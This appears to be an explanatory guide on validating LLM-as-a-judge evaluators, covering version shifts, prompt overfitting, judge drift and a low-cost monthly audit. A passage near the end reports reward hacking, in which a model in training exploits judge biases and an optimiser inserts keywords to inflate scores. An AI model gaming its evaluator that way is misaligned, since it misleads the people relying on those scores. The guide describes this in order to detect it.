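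The best response is to have an expert review the disagreements without knowing which label came from the judge. The expert should also review some items on which the judge and the annotators agree, since otherwise the judge's score can only go up. The refund judge disagreed with the reference label on 19 of 100 replies. Suppose the expert sides with the judge on 6 of them, which would raise the judge's accuracy from 81% to 87%. Suppose the expert also checks 20 of the 81 agreements and finds one where the shared label is wrong, which suggests about 4 such mistakes among the 81. The corrected accuracy is about 83%.

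*JEV-as-a-Judge* followed a similar procedure on a set of 990 items. Human reviewers, who did not see the original labels, checked every item that at least one of two judges had apparently got wrong, plus a sample that both had got right. The researchers used the corrected figures to check their conclusions and kept the original accuracy as their main result.

The company can also add items whose correct answers don't depend on an annotator's skill. For example, if it deletes the deadline from a reply, the correct answer to whether the reply gives a deadline is no. Such items can show that a judge is better than the annotators at finding deadlines, but not that it is better at judging politeness.

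### When to test again

A validation result applies to one judge, one task and one kind of item. These events call for a new test:

| Event | What can go wrong | What to test on |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Scores shift, change order or bunch together | The existing labelled items |
| New prompt or rubric | The wording suits only the items used to tune it | Labelled items not used for tuning |
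| Stronger systems to evaluate | Their mistakes are harder to spot | Newly labelled answers from those systems |
| New language or subject | The judge knows less about it | Labels from fluent speakers or experts |
| Use as a training reward | The trained model learns to exploit the judge's biases | Newly labelled answers from the model during training |

Even a minor update can make a model unusable as a judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. After the update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, the model gave 93% of the proposals one identical score, and 59% of the top 30% changed. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal. The update from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mainly made scores more generous, though 37% of the top 30% changed.

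Zhang and Yang recommend a different remedy for each problem. If all scores have shifted, the team can adjust them. If the order has changed, the team has to rescore the old items with the new version before comparing them with new ones. If the scores have bunched together, the team shouldn't use the new version for that task. They estimate that about 200 verdicts on a fixed set of items are enough to identify the problem. The items must come from the team's own task, because the new Mistral version could still tell good code reviews from bad ones. A new order may be an improvement, as the new Qwen version separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than the old one.

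A new prompt needs a test on items that weren't used to tune it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers tuned a judge's prompt until the judge matched human labels on 80% of 15 software projects. On the full set of 54, the judge matched 51.9%. If the 15 are part of the 54, it matched the human labels on only 16 of the other 39.

Training is the hardest test for a judge, because the model being trained is rewarded for anything that raises its score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Training can raise the score by increasing the bias while quality stays the same or falls. Similarly, in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an automatic optimiser learned to wrap every explanation in keywords that raised the judge's scores.

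*Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects this by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 training steps. A fixed bias in either judge can't make one score rise while the other falls, so a growing gap is a warning sign. The stronger judge can be wrong too, so a team should have people label some of the answers.

### A small recurring audit

Agreement can also fall when nobody has changed the judge. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift and notes that a change in the cases being judged is enough to cause it. Netflix checks for it by having people rate about 300 new texts a week during its tests. If agreement falls too far, an automatic process revises the judge's instructions, and a person reviews the revision before Netflix uses it.

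The refund company could manage with much less. Each month, it could:

1. Run the judge again on the same 100 labelled replies.
2. Have three annotators label 50 new replies, drawn at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. Run the judge on 20 replies with the deadline deleted and 20 with only the wording changed.

At $1 per label, this costs $150 a month plus a few cents or dollars for the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) calls the fixed replies anchors. Their text and labels never change, so if the judge's verdicts on them change by more than its usual noise, the judge has changed. If those verdicts stay the same but the judge agrees less often with the annotators on the new replies, the replies have probably changed. The annotators may also have become stricter, which the company can check by giving them a few old replies to label again.

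With fifty replies, the company can detect only a large drop in agreement. At 81% agreement, the standard error is 5.5 points, so the company should also combine the results from the last four months, which lowers the standard error to 2.8 points. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. After an alarm, the company should label about 100 more replies before replacing the judge.
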